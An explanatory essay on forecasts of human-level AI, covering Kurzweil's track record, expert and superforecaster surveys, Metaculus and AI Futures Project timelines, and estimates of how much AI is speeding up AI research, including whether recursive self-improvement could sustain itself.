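The compression Kurzweil describes keeps all the information in the genome, so it is not undermined by Science 2.0's objection that repeated DNA may still be important. A better objection is that a short set of instructions can be hard to understand. The rules of Go fit on one page, but people took centuries to learn to play it well. DNA also works only inside a living cell, and the genome does not contain the physics that folds proteins and guides growing neurons. Kurzweil's argument limits how much design the brain can contain, but it does not show when scientists will understand that design.

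So far, Allen and Greaves have been right about neuroscience. Researchers still cannot fully emulate a worm with 302 neurons, forty years after mapping its connections. Drug discovery also fits their description of a field where better tools do not guarantee faster progress.

They were wrong to think that useful general software would have to wait for this understanding. They had listed creating something from scratch as one route, and it has gone much further than they expected. A programmer can write a network like GPT-3 in a few hundred lines of code, but the trained network contains 175 billion numbers learned from text. Kurzweil's point that a simple design can produce a complicated mind therefore applies rather well to language models. Researchers do meet a kind of complexity brake when they try to explain how a trained network reaches its answers, which they can do only in part, but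 they didn't need that explanation to build the network.

The two sides also treated hardware and software as more separate than they turned out to be. With more computing power, a neural network can train on more data and become better software, whereas a chess program from 2000 learns nothing new on a faster computer. Allen and Greaves were right that hardware alone is not enough, but they did not foresee how much of the remaining progress would come from more hardware.

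### Kurzweil's track record

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019 and 2029 in enough detail for others to check. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the 2009 chapter into 172 predictions, and nine volunteers rated varying numbers of them on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group on the volunteering website Youtopia also rated the predictions. Armstrong organised a similar exercise for 2019, in which 34 volunteers rated up to 105 predictions each. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

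| Predictions and assessors | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| For 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| For 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil rates himself far more highly, counting 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct, or 127 of 147 in a longer list. Some of this difference comes from wording. One reader of Armstrong's results noted that Kurzweil seemed to count a processor with several cores as several computers, and to call a product common once people could buy it. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* criticized his forecasts more broadly as hard to score.

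These percentages do not directly measure skill. According to *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers were told to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. For 2009, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be conventional. The assessors scored these as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. But many of his predictions were specific enough that 30 percent is much better than guessing. Nobody collected rival forecasts from 1999 to compare with his.

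Kurzweil was weakest on virtual reality. He expected routine phone calls in 2019 to include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes, and every assessor who rated this prediction judged it wrong. He did much better on privacy, predicting that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost every move they made. A reader who looked back at the 1999 book in 2020 found that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had often been right about software, such as speech recognition and live translation, which is the reverse of what Allen and Greaves would have expected.

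Some people who have studied the scores think Kurzweil gets the events right but the dates too early. If he is always about ten years early, his forecast of 2029 becomes 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he says, his thirty-year forecast becomes sixty years, which gives 2059. The scores for 2009 and 2019 don't show which correction is better. Many of the false predictions may also never come true.

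### What current forecasters mean by human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions) and members of the public. Under its strict definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

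The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI existed. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

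The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The chance therefore reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. The calculation is approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

The wording of the same survey also matters. A footnote defines AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work, which is different from beating the 90th percentile. Panellists were also predicting what other panellists would agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report of an earlier question of this type after a reader pointed out an error, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

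AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, asked 2,778 published AI researchers for their predictions in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When AI Impacts asked instead about machines that could take over every occupation, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year difference suggests many respondents did not have a settled view.

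In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI. The weak version has to pass a Turing test, do well on two kinds of written test and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger version must also assemble a model car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the stronger definition may be both too strict, because robotics lags behind other AI, and too lenient, because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. The forecasters are also unusually interested in AI, which may affect their dates.

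The earliest predicted dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human ones working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

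| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Date | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Computer that passes a long Turing test | By 2029 | 1999, repeated in 2024 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | October 2023 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2116 | October 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that beats strong professionals in all non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 | Spring 2026 |
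| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | Spring 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including some robotics | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |

Forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions, since a system could do excellent AI research and still fail as a lawyer. But forecasts of similar milestones also differ. Lifland and colleagues expect white-collar work to be automated more than twenty years earlier than the institute's panel does. The panel answered six months before the news that persuaded Lifland's group, but its members would have to change their minds a great deal to agree.

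### Who expected too little, and who too much

AI researchers have come to expect human-level AI sooner. In AI Impacts' surveys, they forecast that machines could do every task by 2061 when asked in 2016, by 2060 when asked in 2022, and by 2047 when asked in 2023. Superforecasters have also moved their forecasts earlier. In 2022, 33 of them gave a median 25 percent chance that AI would meet Metaculus's definition of AGI by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours.

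Results on specific tests are a fairer check on forecasts, because everyone can see what happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts said 2030 and superforecasters said 2035, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, experts forecast a score of 14 percent, but the best model scored 33 percent.

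The institute's 2026 survey can also be used to look for linear thinking, because the same panellists forecast both METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 and the year in which it would reach eight hours. At the time of the survey, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80 percent success. The middle columns below extend each group's forecast for 2026, first at the same percentage rate and then in a straight line.

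| Group | End of 2026 | Eight hours at the same percentage growth | Eight hours on a straight line | Their own date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | Mid-2028 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | Late 2027 | Spring 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' date fits a straight line. The experts and the public expected even slower progress than a straight line would give, so exponential growth bias alone would not produce a date of 2030. They may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, perhaps because of limits on chips or data. They may also have answered each question without comparing the results.

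The experts' short-term forecasts were also too low. They implied a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run average but much slower than its recent trend. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, about 90 percent of what the experts expected by the end of the year.

People have also expected too much from AI since the field began. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the 1956 Dartmouth conference among its case studies. The conference's organisers proposed that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstract thought.

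In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a detailed scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. They called 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were later. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The section on automated coding in early 2026 had held up well, but the section on the middle of the year had not, because China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort.

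Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2035 during 2025. In early 2026, his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using for programming. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* shows that many other forecasters had moved to earlier dates during 2023 and 2024.

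Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI was also too early at first. In spring 2023, soon after GPT-4 appeared, the median was around 2026. By July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, so the expected wait had shrunk by only about a year after three years of rapid progress. The question's specific requirements may be partly responsible, since few developers have a reason to test a leading model on *Montezuma's Revenge* under Metaculus's rules.

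Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate progress on tests with clear scores and overestimate wider changes in the world. This pattern fits the gap between METR's benchmark tasks and real work, but it does not establish which kind of evidence is the better guide to human-level AI.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies now say that the feedback in Kurzweil's law is happening directly, because their models help build new ones by writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas. If this help becomes large enough, past rates of progress will be a poor guide to future progress.

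Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February, as rated by its own models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. The Random Archivist's *2027*, a personal blog post, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems designing their own successors.

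METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough outside check. METR estimated a roughly twofold speedup, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x, and it guessed that AI accounts for around 80 percent of the current acceleration. These estimates surprised people who follow the subject closely. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts were generally among the bolder ones, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent this year.

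Doubling the pace takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each had supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Total progress then doubles only if algorithms improve three times as fast:

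0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress = constant × √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, tripling the pace of research takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, as Bloom and colleagues found in other fields, so she raises the estimate to about ten times, which would be like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day.

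Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in October, saying the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers.

People can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. A later METR study found a speedup of 4 to 20 percent. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. AI has improved greatly since then, but going from a 20 percent speedup to a twelvefold one within about a year would be extraordinary.

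Cotra's estimate also depends on METR's starting figure. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable choices gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times. By the same method, an acceleration of 1.4 times would take only about three times as much labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. METR adds that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison.

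Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts many of METR's conclusions. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended removing much of the evidence from the public report, saying it could show competitors how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders cannot check how METR reached its 80 percent figure.

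### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A one-time doubling of the pace would bring human-level AI closer without causing an explosion. An explosion would require each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to produce another improvement at least as large in less time, without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that these feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. METR's findings are compatible with this conclusion, since Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and the company keeps adding computing power.

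The outcome depends on how quickly successive improvements get harder. Naam, quoted by the writer Gwern, suggested that the difficulty of designing a mind might grow with the square of its intelligence. In that case, he calculated, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

This calculation contradicts its own example. A team with an intelligence of 1 has already built a mind with an intelligence of 2, which took four units of work. The new mind can do twice as much work in the same time, or eight units, which is enough to build a mind of about 2.8. Later generations reach 3.4 and 3.7, and the series levels off at 4, so progress continues for a while but eventually stops. If the AI can also run many copies of itself or reuse most of the previous design, the series could keep rising. Nobody has measured these quantities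 well enough to tell which case applies.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods to convert METR's estimate into a date. They interpret the estimate to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
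| Anthropic's automation levels, extended | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of productivity, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Even a linear forecast gives a date in 2027 here, while one of the exponential methods gives a later one. The disagreement is now mainly about how good AI already is at research and how good it has to become, rather than about the shape of the curve. If AI already has the judgement of a typical human researcher, as the full model usually assumes, even linear progress would soon bring it to the required level.

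There is good reason to distrust the precise dates. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup this large by November. The researchers kept the model but discarded the simulations that did not match the new figure, and they say they do not yet know why the model was wrong. Such forecasts are also sensitive to the assumed doubling time, as the August version shows. Kokotajlo had assumed that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder required a 20-fold speedup. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times the original speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the date becomes November 2027.

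In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes METR's report seriously but is more cautious than some forecasters, who he worries are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and had little confidence in that conclusion.

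The AI Futures forecasters also assume that companies will go as fast as they can. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If companies or governments act on his call, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive years after 2027 even if the forecasters are right about the technology.
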